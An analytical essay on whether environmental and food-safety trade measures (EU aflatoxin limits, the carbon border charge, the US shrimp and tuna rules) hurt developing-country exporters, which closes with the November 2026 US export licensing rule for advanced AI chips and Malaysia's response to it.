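Aflatoxins are poisons made by moulds that grow on groundnuts, maize and other crops, particularly when farmers cannot dry and store them properly. They can cause liver cancer. In the 1990s European countries set their own limits for aflatoxin B1, the most toxic kind, and these ranged from 1 to 25 parts per billion in groundnuts. The EU planned to replace them with a single limit of 2 parts per billion. The Codex Alimentarius, the international collection of food standards, allowed about 10.

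In the World Bank paper *A race to the top?*, Otsuki, Wilson and Sewadeh (2001) used a gravity model of trade between nine African and 15 European countries from 1989 to 1998 to estimate the effects of the EU's plan. They found that it would make African exports of nuts, cereals and dried fruit 64%, or $670 million, lower than under the international standard. The plan would prevent about 1.4 deaths a year per billion people, or roughly one death every two years in the EU of that time.

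People often cite the $670 million as what Africa stood to lose from the change. But it compares the EU's plan with the Codex standard, which most of the European countries had not been applying. Norbert Wilson, in *A review of empirical studies of the trade and economic effects*, gives figures from which one can rebuild the estimate:

| African exports to Europe, $ million | Actual, 1998 | Under Codex | Under the EU plan |
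|---|---|---|---|
| Cereals | 298 | 500 | 121 |
| Edible nuts | 472 | 538 | 252 |
| Total | 770 | 1,038 | 373 |

The gap between the last two columns is $665 million, or 64% of exports under Codex. Compared with Africa's actual exports, the predicted loss is $397 million, or about half of those exports. (The review's text gives $340 million, which does not match its figures for the two products.) The loss is still very large, but more than a third of the famous figure is sales that Africa had never made.

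Norbert Wilson also points out that a shipment Europe refuses may be sold elsewhere, probably at a lower price. A gravity model of African sales to Europe leaves out that resale, so the whole shipment appears as a loss.

### What happened after the limit took effect

The EU adopted the common limit in 2002. *Aflatoxin Redux* (Xiong and Beghin 2010) examined groundnut exports from the same nine African countries to 13 EU members and Switzerland between 1989 and 2006, and found that the limit had no significant effect. The published version, *Does European aflatoxin regulation hurt groundnut exporters from Africa?* (Xiong and Beghin 2012), reached the same conclusion.

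One reason for the disagreement is that the earlier researchers had each country's limit for only one year and had to assume it never changed. If a country with a strict limit buys few African groundnuts every year, the limit may be the cause, or its shoppers may prefer other nuts. Researchers cannot tell which explanation is right unless the limit changes. Xiong and Beghin could compare each importer with itself before and after 2002. When they ignored the importers' other differences, as an earlier groundnut study by Otsuki's team had done, they found a similar effect. A 10% stricter limit went with nearly 10% lower exports of edible groundnuts and groundnut oil. When they allowed for those differences, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

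The two teams also treated cases of zero trade differently. In 88% of the records for edible groundnuts, an African country sold none to a particular European country that year. Otsuki's team left such cases out of the groundnut study, so it could not show whether strict limits stopped trade from starting. Xiong and Beghin included them and found no significant effect on whether trade started either.

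They concluded that African exporters' main problem was supply. Countries with more groundnuts to export sold more to Europe, whatever the limit. The contamination data fit this explanation. PACA (2015), the African Union's aflatoxin partnership, reports that contamination in many African countries exceeds both the EU standard of 4 parts per billion for all aflatoxins and the American standard of 20. A shipment with 30 parts per billion would fail both, as well as the Codex limit of 15. Europe's stricter limit makes a difference only for shipments with between 4 and 15, which Codex would allow.

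But the later study has weaknesses too. It measured supply by a country's total groundnut exports. If the EU limit had discouraged farmers from growing for export at all, total exports would also have fallen, and the analysis would have counted the limit's effect as a drop in supply. Xiong and Beghin tested for this problem and found no sign of it. The results for groundnut oil are also very imprecise. One estimate implies that a 10% stricter limit cut exports by about 13%, but the margin of error is wide enough to include zero, so the study didn't detect an effect on oil exports or rule one out.

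Xiong and Beghin also retested only groundnuts, and cereals account for more than half of the $670 million, so their work does not refute the whole estimate. The wider study did, however, also rely on limits that never changed. The later finding deserves more weight for groundnuts because Xiong and Beghin could observe what exporters did after the rule changed. The part of the $670 million that comes from cereals and other nuts is still a forecast.

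### Farm standards in general

*The Impact of Regulations on Agricultural Trade*, by Disdier, Fontagné and Mimouni, covers all kinds of sanitary and technical rules rather than rules on one toxin. It examines 690 farm and food products traded in 2004 and converts each rule into the tariff that would have reduced imports by the same amount. It finds that the rules significantly reduced developing countries' exports to OECD members but did not affect trade between OECD members.

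The EU's rules covered only about 12% of its farm and food imports, compared with 58% for the United States. But the EU's rules seemed to restrict trade more. The estimated effect on developing countries was about twice as large for European imports as for the OECD as a whole. The effect also varied widely by product. Rules were associated with much less trade in cut flowers, drinks and tobacco, but with more trade in cereals, coffee and spices.

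The researchers also looked for signs of protectionism by counting how many countries regulated each product, and treated a product as suspicious if five or fewer did. Only 20 of the 690 products met that test. The test is crude, since a government can write a common type of rule to suit its own farmers, and a country that acts alone may just be early. The result does suggest that few food rules are the invention of a single government. A larger problem is that the study covers only one year, so, like the early aflatoxin work, it cannot show what happened when a rule changed.

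In *Product Standards and Firms' Export Decisions*, Fernandes, Ferro and Wilson (2015) dealt with this by following individual companies. They combined customs records for every exporter in 42 developing countries with the pesticide limits that 63 importing countries set for 243 farm products between 2006 and 2012. They then compared the same company selling the same product to the same country in different years, as that country's limits became stricter or looser relative to those in the company's home country.

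When the importing country's limits became relatively stricter, companies were less likely to export there and less likely to enter the market. Those that did export sold less. Small exporters suffered more than large ones. Export prices did not rise significantly, so they did not make up for the lost sales. The 2015 paper is inconclusive about whether strict limits also drove existing exporters out of the market. The published version, *Product Standards and Firms' Export Decisions* (Fernandes, Ferro and Wilson, 2019), covers 80 importing countries and reports that they did.

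The cost of compliance helps to explain why size matters. Fernandes and colleagues cite a World Bank survey of firms in 16 developing countries, which put the one-off cost of meeting foreign technical requirements at an average of $425,000 a firm, or 4.7% of value added. Those figures imply a firm with value added of about $9 million a year. A firm a tenth of that size would need nearly half of its yearly value added to cover the same cost. *The Effect of Product Standards on Agricultural Exports*, a country-level study that used the same kind of pesticide data, also suggests that the main difficulty is entering a market. Strict pesticide limits made two countries less likely to trade a product at all, but mostly did not change how much they traded once they did.

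Other studies have found that standards increase trade. *Trade Costs and Demand-Enhancing Effects of Agrifood Standards* (2021) found that standards on the fruit, nuts and vegetables that sub-Saharan Africa sells to rich countries raised costs and prices but also the volume sold. A buyer who cannot judge a mango's safety by looking at it may buy more if the seller has had to meet a standard. Mangelsdorf, Portugal-Perez and Wilson, in *Food standards and exports*, found that China's own food standards helped its exports of seven products between 1992 and 2008, probably for the same reason.

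The results are too mixed for an average across all standards to be very informative. *Non-Tariff Measures and U.S. Agricultural Exports* cites a 2019 review by Santeramo and Lamonaca, who concluded that the effects are mostly case-specific, depending on the countries, the products and the type of rule.

*Trade Barriers or Safety Standards?*, a working paper from the Indian Institute of Foreign Trade, uses more recent data on fruit sold by 42 exporting countries to 40 importers from 1996 to 2023. Each additional pesticide limit reduced exports from lower-middle-income countries by 0.61% and increased those from richer countries by 0.71%. If these effects compound, ten new limits would reduce the first group's exports by about 6% and increase the second's by about 7%. A standard can therefore shift trade from poorer suppliers to richer ones while leaving the total almost unchanged.

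### Vegetables and wages in Senegal

Trade figures do not show what happens to the people who grow and pack the crops. *Trade, Standards, and Poverty* (Maertens and Swinnen, 2009) surveyed companies and households in Senegal's vegetable export industry. It found that exports had grown sharply even as European standards became much stricter, and that this trade contributed a good deal to rural incomes. A longer summary of the paper estimates that the exports had reduced poverty in the region by about 12 percentage points and halved extreme poverty.

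The stricter standards changed who grew the vegetables. Export companies had bought from small farmers under contract, but they moved much of their production to large estates, where they could control spraying and hygiene themselves. Small farmers lost contracts, as critics of standards had predicted. But the estates hired many workers, and the poorest families, who had rarely received contracts, could get these jobs. Later surveys in Senegal found the largest income gains among the poorest half of the rural population.

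These findings show that an export industry can grow and reduce poverty under strict standards, but not that the standards caused the growth, which might have been faster without them. Families with estate jobs may already have been better placed to earn money. Farmers who lose contracts may not be the people who get those jobs.

Private certification seems to have improved some of this work. *Private Standards, Trade and Poverty* (Colen, Maertens and Swinnen, 2012) found that workers at bean and mango exporters certified under GlobalGAP, the standard St Vincent had complained about, earned more per day and stayed employed for longer, but that their contracts were no more secure.

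### Forecasts for the carbon border charge

The main early forecast for developing countries is UNCTAD's *A European Union Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (2021), published in the same month as the Commission's proposal. UNCTAD simulated the charge at $44 and $88 a tonne of carbon dioxide. Developing countries' exports in the affected industries would fall by an average of 1.4% at the lower price and 2.4% at the higher one. At $44, their combined income would fall by $5.9 billion a year, while developed countries' income would rise by $2.5 billion.

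The averages hide large differences, including within Africa:

| | Energy-intensive exports at $44 | At $88 | Yearly income at $44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | −5.0% | −8.7% | −$219 million |
| South Africa | −4.5% | −7.6% | −$816 million |
| Morocco | −1.1% | −2.0% | +$23 million |
| Mozambique | +1.9% | +3.7% | +$34 million |
| India | −2.9% | −4.7% | −$1,047 million |
| China | −2.0% | −3.5% | −$372 million |
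| Brazil | −1.5% | −2.8% | −$444 million |

Mozambique gains in the simulation only because UNCTAD assumed an exemption for the least developed countries that the EU never granted, so the result can't be used to predict how Mozambique will fare. The simulation probably overstates most other countries' losses, because it also applied the charge to paper, glass, refined oil and most chemicals, which the EU has left out so far.

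Critics of CBAM usually quote the $5.9 billion loss without mentioning the first step of UNCTAD's simulation, a carbon price in the EU alone. That step cost the EU about $53 billion a year, while developing countries gained $1.2 billion, partly because some heavy industry moved to them. Adding CBAM then cost developing countries the $5.9 billion, which left them about $4.7 billion worse off than with no EU climate policy at all, a small fraction of what the carbon price cost the EU.

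But the charge's environmental benefit was also small. With a carbon price of $44 a tonne, the charge reduced leakage from 13.3% to 5.2% of the EU's emissions cuts, yet world emissions fell by only 27 million tonnes, or 0.1%. World income fell by $3.4 billion, or about $125 for each tonne avoided, nearly three times the carbon price. The EU can reply that its industries would never have accepted a high carbon price at home without a border charge, but the simulation cannot test this.

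### What trade data from 2026 can show

Trade figures from 2026 cannot yet test these forecasts. UNCTAD's main scenarios had no free allowances, so they describe conditions closer to those of 2034, when the charge on the steel in the earlier example would be more than twice what it is in 2026. Importers have not yet paid the charge, and they had a reason to bring steel in before January 2026 to avoid it. In October 2025 the Commission also proposed cutting the EU's duty-free steel import quotas by nearly half. A drop in steel imports in 2026 could therefore have several causes.

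The EUDR does not apply yet, so it has no enforcement record. Buyers may already have been dropping suppliers who cannot map their farms, which might partly explain the recent fall in EU palm oil imports, but the phase-out of palm diesel also reduces imports. Customs records like those Fernandes and colleagues used should eventually show whether small exporters have left the European market. They will not show which farmers lost their buyer, because an Indonesian smallholder who sells to a collector never appears in them. Identifying those farmers will take household surveys, which researchers need to begin before the rule applies to have a baseline.

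### Who loses, who gains, and what help can do

The best-supported claim is that strict standards hurt small exporters more than large ones. It comes from the study with the strongest design and is consistent with the cost figures. Small farmers may also lose their contracts when companies move production onto their own estates, as in Senegal.

The evidence that the poorest countries lose most is weaker than campaigners suggest. The Indian fruit study found losses for lower-middle-income countries, a group that includes India and Kenya but not the very poorest. The study of sub-Saharan exports found that standards increased trade. The poorest countries sell so little of many regulated goods that statistical studies have little data on them, and countries that never entered a market have no sales there to lose.

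Large exporters that already comply with a standard can gain from having fewer competitors. Standards can also benefit countries with cleaner factories, workers on new estates, and consumers who avoid contaminated food. Studies that look only at trade leave out the benefit to consumers.

It is harder to say how much exporters benefit from help with compliance. The aflatoxin evidence suggests that better drying and storage would do more for African groundnut exporters than a looser European limit, since much of the crop would fail even the looser limit. Fernandes and colleagues found that strict limits deterred a company less if others from its country already sold the same product in that market, which suggests that knowledge and shared services matter. They recommend that governments build testing laboratories and make it easier to import the right inputs. Neither study compared exporters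 who received such help with similar ones who did not, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Donors could measure it by introducing support for mapping or testing one district at a time and checking a few years later which farmers were still selling abroad.

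## Which industries gained, and how the cases compare

Trade data can show that small exporters lost sales under a standard, but not whether anyone in the importing country wanted that to happen. Campaigners and domestic producers have often supported the same measure for different reasons, a kind of alliance economists call "bootleggers and Baptists".

### Yandle's theory

The name comes from American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because their legal competitors had to shut for the day. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle used the example to explain why industries had not always opposed the costly new regulations he reviewed while working in government. Some had even feared that he would succeed in getting rid of the proposals. He concluded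 that a carefully written rule can protect firms from competition while the public sees only its benefits.

Sixteen years later, Yandle argued in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* that lasting regulation of this kind needs both groups. The Baptists provide a moral argument that politicians can use in public, and the bootleggers provide money. The bootleggers care most about the details. For example, they want a ban on legal Sunday sales but not on drinking.

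Yandle's best example is a 1977 US law that made every new coal-fired power station install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if it burned low-sulphur coal. Most environmental groups welcomed the law. So did mining interests in the eastern United States, whose coal was high in sulphur, because power companies now had less reason to switch to cleaner coal from the West. A limit on emissions would have let each company choose between scrubbers and cleaner coal, whichever was cheaper.

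The theory is easy to apply too freely because nearly every rule helps some firm, so anyone looking for a bootlegger afterwards will probably find one. A better test is to compare the rules governments extended to foreigners with those they did not.

### DeSombre's study of American sanctions

DeSombre (1995), in *Baptists and Bootleggers for the Environment*, traced the history of 13 American laws that used or threatened import restrictions to make other countries adopt conservation measures. She found that they were not simply attempts by industry to gain protection. They tended to develop like this:

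1. Environmentalists ask for a rule at home, and the industry may fight it.
2. The rule passes, and American firms bear a cost that their foreign competitors avoid.
3. The industry joins the environmentalists in demanding that foreigners follow the rule or lose the American market.

DeSombre (2000), in *Domestic Sources of International Policy*, examined which major American regulations on endangered species, air pollution and fisheries the United States had tried to extend abroad, and how well it had succeeded. She argues that regulation at home gives environmentalists and firms, formerly opponents, a reason to work together, because environmentalists want wider protection and firms want their competitors to face the same costs.

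DeSombre's firms wanted to remove a disadvantage, which is easier to defend than seeking an advantage, as Yandle's bootleggers did. But the same rule can cost foreign firms more. Suppose a device adds $50 to the cost of a tonne of shrimp from a large American trawler and $200 to a tonne from a small Indian one. If the rule applies to both, the American firm gains $150 a tonne over its Indian competitor compared with when neither used the device.

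### What the lobbying record shows

**Gulf shrimpers** fit DeSombre's pattern best. *The Under-Examined Trade-Environment Linkage* (Shaffer 2005) reports that the only sponsors of the shrimp import law were members of Congress from the Gulf Coast. They proposed it after Louisiana and its shrimpers had failed in court to block the domestic turtle rules. Shaffer concludes that producers used environmental concerns to hide selfish motives, but the shrimpers have been fairly open about theirs. In 2020 the Southern Shrimp Alliance, a trade group, called enforcement of the law essential to "maintaining a level playing field".

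Here the producers do some of the monitoring themselves, which Yandle expected bootleggers to leave to Baptists. National Fisherman's *Shrimpers demands action on turtle conservation standards* reports that the Alliance and another shrimpers' group asked the State Department to suspend the certificates of Peru and Guatemala, saying that Guatemala appeared to make no checks at sea. Other American companies wanted the imports. The court record published by Leagle lists the National Fisheries Institute, whose members include seafood importers, on the government's side against the shrimpers and environmentalists.

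**The tuna industry** was divided from the start. Foreign boats caught 60% of the tuna canned in the United States in 1976, according to Schoell (1999), a historian of the San Diego fleet. The fleet lobbied for duties on this tuna, but the canners wanted cheap fish and opposed them. The fleet had fought the 1972 law on marine mammals but supported the import rules of 1984 and 1988. There was also an environmental case for those rules. *Legislative Notice #32 (1997)*, a US Senate briefing, attributes the rise in dolphin deaths during the 1980s largely to foreign boats.

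The boat owners opposed the dolphin-safe label of 1990, which restricted their own fishing. The canners could accept it because they had moved much of their work to places such as Thailand and American Samoa and could buy tuna from the western Pacific. Watson (2015), in *'Dolphin Safe' Labels On Canned Tuna Are A Fraud*, argues that the label gives cover to a handful of big brands. Those brands may well have gained from it, but they had agreed to buy only dolphin-safe tuna after a consumer boycott, so there is little evidence that they sought the rule to keep Mexican tuna out.

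The fleet did badly. Schoell reports that San Diego had 30 large tuna boats in January 1990 and eight about two years after the canners' announcement. By the mid-1990s American boat owners wanted Congress to lift the embargo and relax the label, which put them on the same side as Mexico.

The environmentalists split too. Greenpeace withdrew its support for the sanctions in 1992 and joined four other groups in the talks on a regional agreement (Wong 2000, *The Crumbling of a Fragile Alliance*). Critics called the five groups the "Slaughterhouse Five". One reason for the split was that other ways of catching tuna kill other animals. Wong gives estimates that setting nets around dolphins 10,000 times would kill 5,000 dolphins and waste 70,000 small tuna. Setting them around floating logs as many times would kill only 25 dolphins, but would waste 130 million small tuna and kill about 140,000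 sharks and 1,000 turtles.

Producers also pay for campaigns against trade measures. According to Environment Hawaii's *Proposed Rule to Protect Marine Mammals Draws Critical Comments from All Quarters*, the companies in Mexico's tuna fleet were among the chief backers of the Campaign for Eco-Safe Tuna, which attacked the American rules.

**European oilseed growers** openly pressured the French government. In June 2018 French farmers' unions blockaded refineries and fuel depots over the oil company Total's plan to make diesel from imported palm oil, and that December parliament voted to end palm fuel's tax advantage. The evidence is weaker for the EU-wide phase-out, consisting mostly of the European Parliament's praise for rapeseed and sunflower oil and estimates of who would gain. In 2026 biodiesel makers and oilseed crushers did lobby for the veto that kept soy off the high-risk list, but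 rapeseed growers compete with soy as well as palm, so the veto may not have helped them.

**European steelmakers** wanted both the carbon border charge and their free allowances, but they are losing the allowances, which an industry that controlled the law would have kept. Whether they gain overall depends on how much the charge raises prices in Europe and how many sales they lose outside Europe to competitors who may pay no carbon price. It is hard to tell how much their support mattered, because the EU needed some way to address carbon leakage before it could end the allowances.

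### Why producer support proves little

Domestic producers will often support a sincere environmental measure as well as a pretext for protectionism. Suppose half of all environmental trade measures are pretexts, and producers back 90% of the pretexts and 70% of the sincere measures. Producer support then raises the chance that a measure is a pretext from 50% to only 56%. Now suppose that 60% of pretexts exempt a domestic product that does similar damage, but only 10% of sincere measures do. Such an exemption, considered alone, raises the chance from 50% to 86%. These percentages are invented, but they show why a measure's design is better evidence than its supporters.

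The French palm tax and Indonesia's nickel ban are fairly clear examples, since the first spared rapeseed fuel and the second spared local smelters.

Refusing to accept an equally effective foreign method is a weaker sign of industry lobbying. American officials did this to the Asian shrimp exporters, but a rigid rule may come from overworked regulators instead. Yandle noted in 1983 that regulators like simple, uniform rules because these are easier to enforce and leave less room for mistakes.

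A government also invites suspicion when it rejects an alternative that would protect the environment equally well and cost exporters less. The United States could have given foreign tuna fleets a fixed limit on dolphin deaths in advance, as it did for its own fleet. That would have made compliance easier without putting more dolphins at risk. But careless drafting could explain the lack of such a limit as well as protectionism could.

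A change in the official justification can also be informative. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a review of Yandle's theory, finds that the moral arguments that win vary greatly from one American administration to the next. For example, Congress passed the bonuses for American-made clean energy equipment in a climate law, and a later administration defended them at the WTO as a matter of public morals, but the same manufacturers benefited throughout.

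### The cases side by side

The table covers measures that one country or bloc adopted on its own. The first eight are from rich countries and the last four from developing ones.

| Measure | Stated aim | Likely domestic winners | Main objectors | Legal outcome | What changed in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US tuna embargo | Save dolphins | Tuna fleet, at first | Mexico, European Community | US lost twice; neither ruling adopted | Regional limits on dolphin deaths; market reopened in 2000 |
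| US dolphin-safe label | Inform shoppers, save dolphins | Canners using other oceans | Mexico | US lost, then won in 2018 | Stricter rules for other oceans; Mexico's main method still excluded |
| US shrimp ban | Save turtles | Gulf shrimpers | India, Malaysia, Pakistan, Thailand | US lost in 1998, won in 2001 | More flexible rules; ban remains |
| Austrian timber label | Protect tropical forests | Perhaps temperate timber producers | ASEAN | No ruling | Compulsory label dropped in 1993 |
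| EU palm fuel phase-out | Cut emissions from land clearing | Rapeseed growers | Indonesia, Malaysia | Aim accepted; EU lost on how it ran the scheme | Phase-out continues; update vetoed |
| EU deforestation rules | Protect forests | None obvious | Indonesia, Malaysia, Brazil and others | No ruling | Two one-year delays |
| EU carbon border charge | Prevent carbon leakage | Steelmakers, in part | India, China, South Africa, Brazil, Russia | No ruling | Charge applies from 2026 |
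| US clean energy bonuses | Clean energy, local industry | Steel and equipment makers | China | US lost in 2026; appealed into the void | No duty to comply |
| Brazil's retread ban | Reduce waste and disease | Local retreaders | European Communities | Brazil lost because of exceptions | Exceptions closed; ban remains |
| China's rare earth quotas | Conserve minerals, cut pollution | Chinese manufacturers | US, EU, Japan | China lost in 2014 | Quotas dropped in 2015 |
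| Indonesia's nickel ban | Conserve ore, enforce mining rules | Smelters in Indonesia | EU | Indonesia lost in 2022; appealed into the void | Ban remains |
| India's solar content rule | Clean and secure energy | Cell and panel makers | US | India lost in 2016 | Rule ended; tariffs and subsidies followed |

Tribunals usually accepted a measure's aim but faulted the way the government had applied it. DeSombre and Barkin (2002), in *Turtles and Trade*, conclude from the shrimp rulings that the WTO willingly accepts unilateral environmental restrictions, subject to conditions on how countries apply them. They add that the 1998 decisions against the United States attracted wide attention, while the 2001 decision in its favour went almost unnoticed.

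A government can sometimes comply by making its measure stricter, as Brazil did with tyres. Tucker (2015) suggests that the tuna label rulings could be read as requiring the United States to impose the same standard everywhere. A uniform standard removes the discrimination but doesn't help exporters who can't meet it.

But better administration could not have saved the tuna embargo, which both panels rejected as a way to change other countries' policies, or measures designed mainly for other purposes, such as China's rare earth quotas and the Indian and American rules favouring local equipment.

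Developing countries seldom got a measure repealed. Of the eight rich-country measures in the table, only Austria's was withdrawn mainly because exporters objected. The United States reopened its market to Mexican tuna once Mexico accepted binding limits on dolphin deaths. Rich countries did better as complainants, since China and India dropped two of the four developing-country measures. The sample is small, however, and those two measures had weak environmental defences.

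Exporters more often won time, flexibility or offers of money. The EU delayed its deforestation rules and offered India money to help cut emissions. The United States made its shrimp rules more flexible, and by 2021 about 40 countries had certificates, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Shrimp Import Legislation for Sea Turtle Conservation*. Mexico got none of these in the dispute over the tuna label.

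The United States has also extended its approach to tuna to foreign fisheries in general. Kanters (2025), in *NOAA Import Restrictions Under MMPA Impacts Tuna*, reports that from 2026 it requires them to protect marine mammals about as well as its own fisheries do. It had already approved every fishery in 89 countries.

Exporting countries have stayed united more often in speeches than in negotiations. Mexico did not press its victory in the tuna case while it was negotiating NAFTA, and only Malaysia went back to the WTO over shrimp. India settled for promises on the carbon charge in its trade deal with the EU, then attacked such measures in Bonn a few months later. But ASEAN stayed united against Austria until Austria dropped its compulsory label. Thailand also stayed in the shrimp case after it got its certificate, which the United States could have withdrawn. A trade agreement is harder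 to withdraw than a certificate, so it gives a government a better reason to settle.

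## The US chip rule of November 2026 and how developing countries responded

In November 2026 the United States began requiring export licences for advanced AI chips sent to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. All five belong to the G77, and all five had opposed environmental trade measures. Malaysia and Thailand had challenged the shrimp ban, Indonesia had fought the palm oil rules, Singapore had objected to Austria's timber label at the GATT, and Brazil was a leading critic of the EU's carbon charge. But two weeks after the chip rule appeared, Malaysia's trade minister asked the United States to help enforce it.

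The environmental measures limited what these countries could sell. The chip rule limits what they can buy, and who may use it afterwards.

### Why AI chips can be controlled

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips running together for weeks or months. The American company Nvidia designs most of these chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. A government with power over any of these steps can restrict the supply.

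The United States also claims authority over chips made abroad. Under its foreign direct product rule, a chip made in Taiwan with certain American technology or software can require an American export licence for shipment to Malaysia.

Computing power is harder to control than the chips that supply it, because a company can rent a chip in another country and use it over the internet. The United States has barred Chinese companies from importing advanced chips since 2022, and they reportedly turned to leasing computing power from data centres in South-East Asia (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, are harder still to control, because they are stored in a file and anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines.

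### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration tried to deal with chips, rented computing and weights together. In January 2025, a week before it left office, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted the world into three groups:

| Group | Members | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies | The United States and 18 others, including Japan, Britain and Germany | Almost unrestricted |
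| Middle group | Most of the world, including Brazil, India, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand | Licences, with a cap for each country |
| Arms-embargoed countries | About two dozen, including China and Russia | In effect barred |

The caps were measured in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has a TPP of about 15,800. A country in the middle group could import up to 790 million TPP by the end of 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s. A single large data centre could use that many.

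There were several ways around the cap. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer, did not count towards it. A government that signed a security agreement with the United States could have its cap doubled, and individual companies could apply for larger allowances. Companies from the allied group got the most generous terms. Once approved, they could build in middle-group countries without counting towards the cap, provided that they kept at least 75% of their AI computing in allied countries and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. A big American cloud company could therefore have built far more in Malaysia than most Malaysian companies could.

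The rule also required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted models whose developers had published the weights, because anyone could already obtain them.

Some of the loudest objections came from rich countries and American companies. Nvidia attacked the rule as soon as it appeared. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the allied group, and the European Commission complained about the treatment of the other 17, which included Poland. China's commerce ministry said the United States was stretching the idea of national security and breaking trade rules.

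On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It said the rule would have burdened American companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Morrison Foerster, describes protests from industry and from American partners and allies as the background to the decision. Developing countries in the middle group benefited from the withdrawal, but there is little sign that they caused it.

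The administration promised a replacement, and for eighteen months companies were unsure which parts of the old rule still mattered. The November 2026 rule formally repealed most of it, including the control on model weights.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

The new rule came out on 16 November and took effect on the 19th. Its official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), creates two separate licence requirements. (The bureau is the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls.)

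**Remote computing.** An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will supply a significant volume of computing power to Chinese companies. The rule also covers companies from Macau and from other countries under an American arms embargo. A company's nationality depends on where its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a Chinese firm can't avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. Officials will consider each application on its merits.

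Morrison Foerster explains that "significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. Data centres networked into one system count together. The requirement also applies if a centre imports its chips for local customers and later starts serving Chinese ones. Centres that already supplied Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence or risk being refused chips in future. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts to users, such as those used by online shops and social media companies.

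An exporter also needs a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, whoever the final customers are. The bureau says the risk that someone will divert the chips is higher than normal in these countries. The Commerce Department can add other countries. This requirement does not apply if the company receiving the chips, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter files certain reports.

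Suppose four companies each want to put 2,000 H100s in a new data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore:

| Owner | H100s rented to Chinese AI companies | Remote computing licence | Five-country licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | None | No | No |
| Malaysian | None | No | Yes |
| American | 1,000 (15.8 million TPP) | Yes | No |
| Malaysian | 500 (7.9 million TPP) | No | Yes |

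The American owner therefore has no special right to serve Chinese customers, but it has the advantage of being able to serve everyone else without waiting for permission. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) describes the result as a two-tier environment, in which local and other non-American operators face strict licensing while Amazon, Microsoft and Google are exempt.

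An exemption that favours domestic companies is one of the better signs of protectionism, but this one also has a plausible security reason. American authorities can inspect and prosecute an American parent company much more easily than a foreign one, which explains why they might trust Microsoft more than an unknown start-up in Johor. This is a weaker reason for making a long-established Japanese or Singaporean company get a licence for every shipment to Malaysia, since the bureau could have exempted such companies if they submitted to the same checks.

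The bureau also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It lists possible consequences, including tighter licensing, a lower status in the export control system and restrictions on imports from those countries. The threat to restrict imports is a form of linkage, because it would make access to the American market depend on how well a country polices its data centres.

The rule was issued without long consultation. It is already in force, though the public may comment until 19 January 2027. The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), unusually attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, links the timing to accusations that the Commerce Department had ignored smuggling, and notes that President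 Trump was about to meet President Xi in Shenzhen.

The immediate controversy concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for data centres in the region. American and Singaporean authorities are investigating whether it helped get round the controls. The company denies this. Renting computing power to Chinese companies, unlike smuggling chips to them, had been legal until the new rule, according to Garekar. The rule is stricter about some past arrangements, but Morrison Foerster calls its claims about them contestable.

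### Malaysia

Malaysia has said the most about the rule of any country in South-East Asia, and may have the most to lose. Data centres and cloud computing accounted for RM123.5 billion, or 35.2%, of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, Mustaffa reports. Some of these projects depend on Chinese customers. A source who used to manage one of them told Mustaffa that up to half of the capacity under contract in South-East Asia might never be built, though a single anonymous estimate is weak evidence. A property consultant in the same article said investors had become choosier but had not left.

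On 12 November, before the rule appeared, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that the government was considering a law to let it monitor data centres and their use of advanced chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026).

On 18 November, two days after the United States issued the rule, Johari said that data centres should comply with it. He told Reuters that the rule would give investors "clear direction", as AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports. But he also said that Malaysia had received no evidence of illegal re-exports by companies in its data centres and could not act on accusations alone. His ministry was asking the US embassy and American trade officials how the licences would work and what the rule meant for centres that sell computing to third parties,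 according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). The ministry planned to pass the answers on to all 117 approved data centre projects.

On 24 November the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related entities, three of them listed under Malaysia. Malaysia responded by telling data centres not to host the seven, lease them space or provide them with services. Its trade ministry said the country would not let itself become a channel for evading export controls.

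On 1 December Johari told parliament that the government did not know who was importing the chips. He had asked the United States for a list of the importers, so that Malaysia could keep its own register and check whether the equipment later left the country, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to aid enforcement* (2026). He also complained about not having the names, asking "How do they expect us to enforce", as quoted in The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

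Malaysia is asking a foreign authority for a list of what is inside Malaysian data centres. This is an odd reversal of the dispute over deforestation, in which Indonesia objected to giving a foreign authority the locations of its farms. The list would help Malaysia enforce the American rule, and would also give it information about an industry that it has so far approved without tracking closely.

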